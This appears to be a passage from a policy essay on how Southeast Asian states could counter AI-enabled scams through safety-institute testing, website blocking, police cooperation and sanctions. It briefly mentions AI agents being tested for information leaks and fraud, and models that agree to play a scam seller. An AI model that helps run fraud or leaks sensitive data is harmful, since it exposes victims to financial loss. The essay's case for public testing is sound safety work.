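AI safety institutes are public bodies that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Singapore named a university research centre as its institute in 2024. In 2025 it led part of a joint exercise in which institutes from several countries tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information and for fraud. Malaysia is developing its own institute to research, test and assess AI safety risks, according to Xinhua.

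A state can run such tests without building models or spending much. The conversations in Squire's garden furniture experiment cost roughly US$18 in total to run. An institute in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta could repeat it every month in Malay, Indonesian, Khmer and Vietnamese, and publish which models refuse to play the seller. Staff time would cost far more than computing. It is less certain that developers would respond, although a public ranking might embarrass those whose models did worst.

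Detection tools have a more limited record. Singapore has committed S$50 million to a centre for online safety technology, whose work includes tools for detecting deepfakes. SATIS blocked 50,000 websites, but this count does not measure how many people it kept from losing money, because a gang can register a new address within minutes. Sharing the blocked addresses with other countries would still take little effort and be useful, because a site blocked in Singapore can remain open to someone in Johor Bahru, just across the border.

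The outside help with the best-documented results came from the FRONTIER+ police network, whose members have jointly frozen stolen money, rather than from an AI programme. American sanctions probably did more to close Cambodian banks than any training course for bank supervisors. Both worked through money and contacts that already existed.
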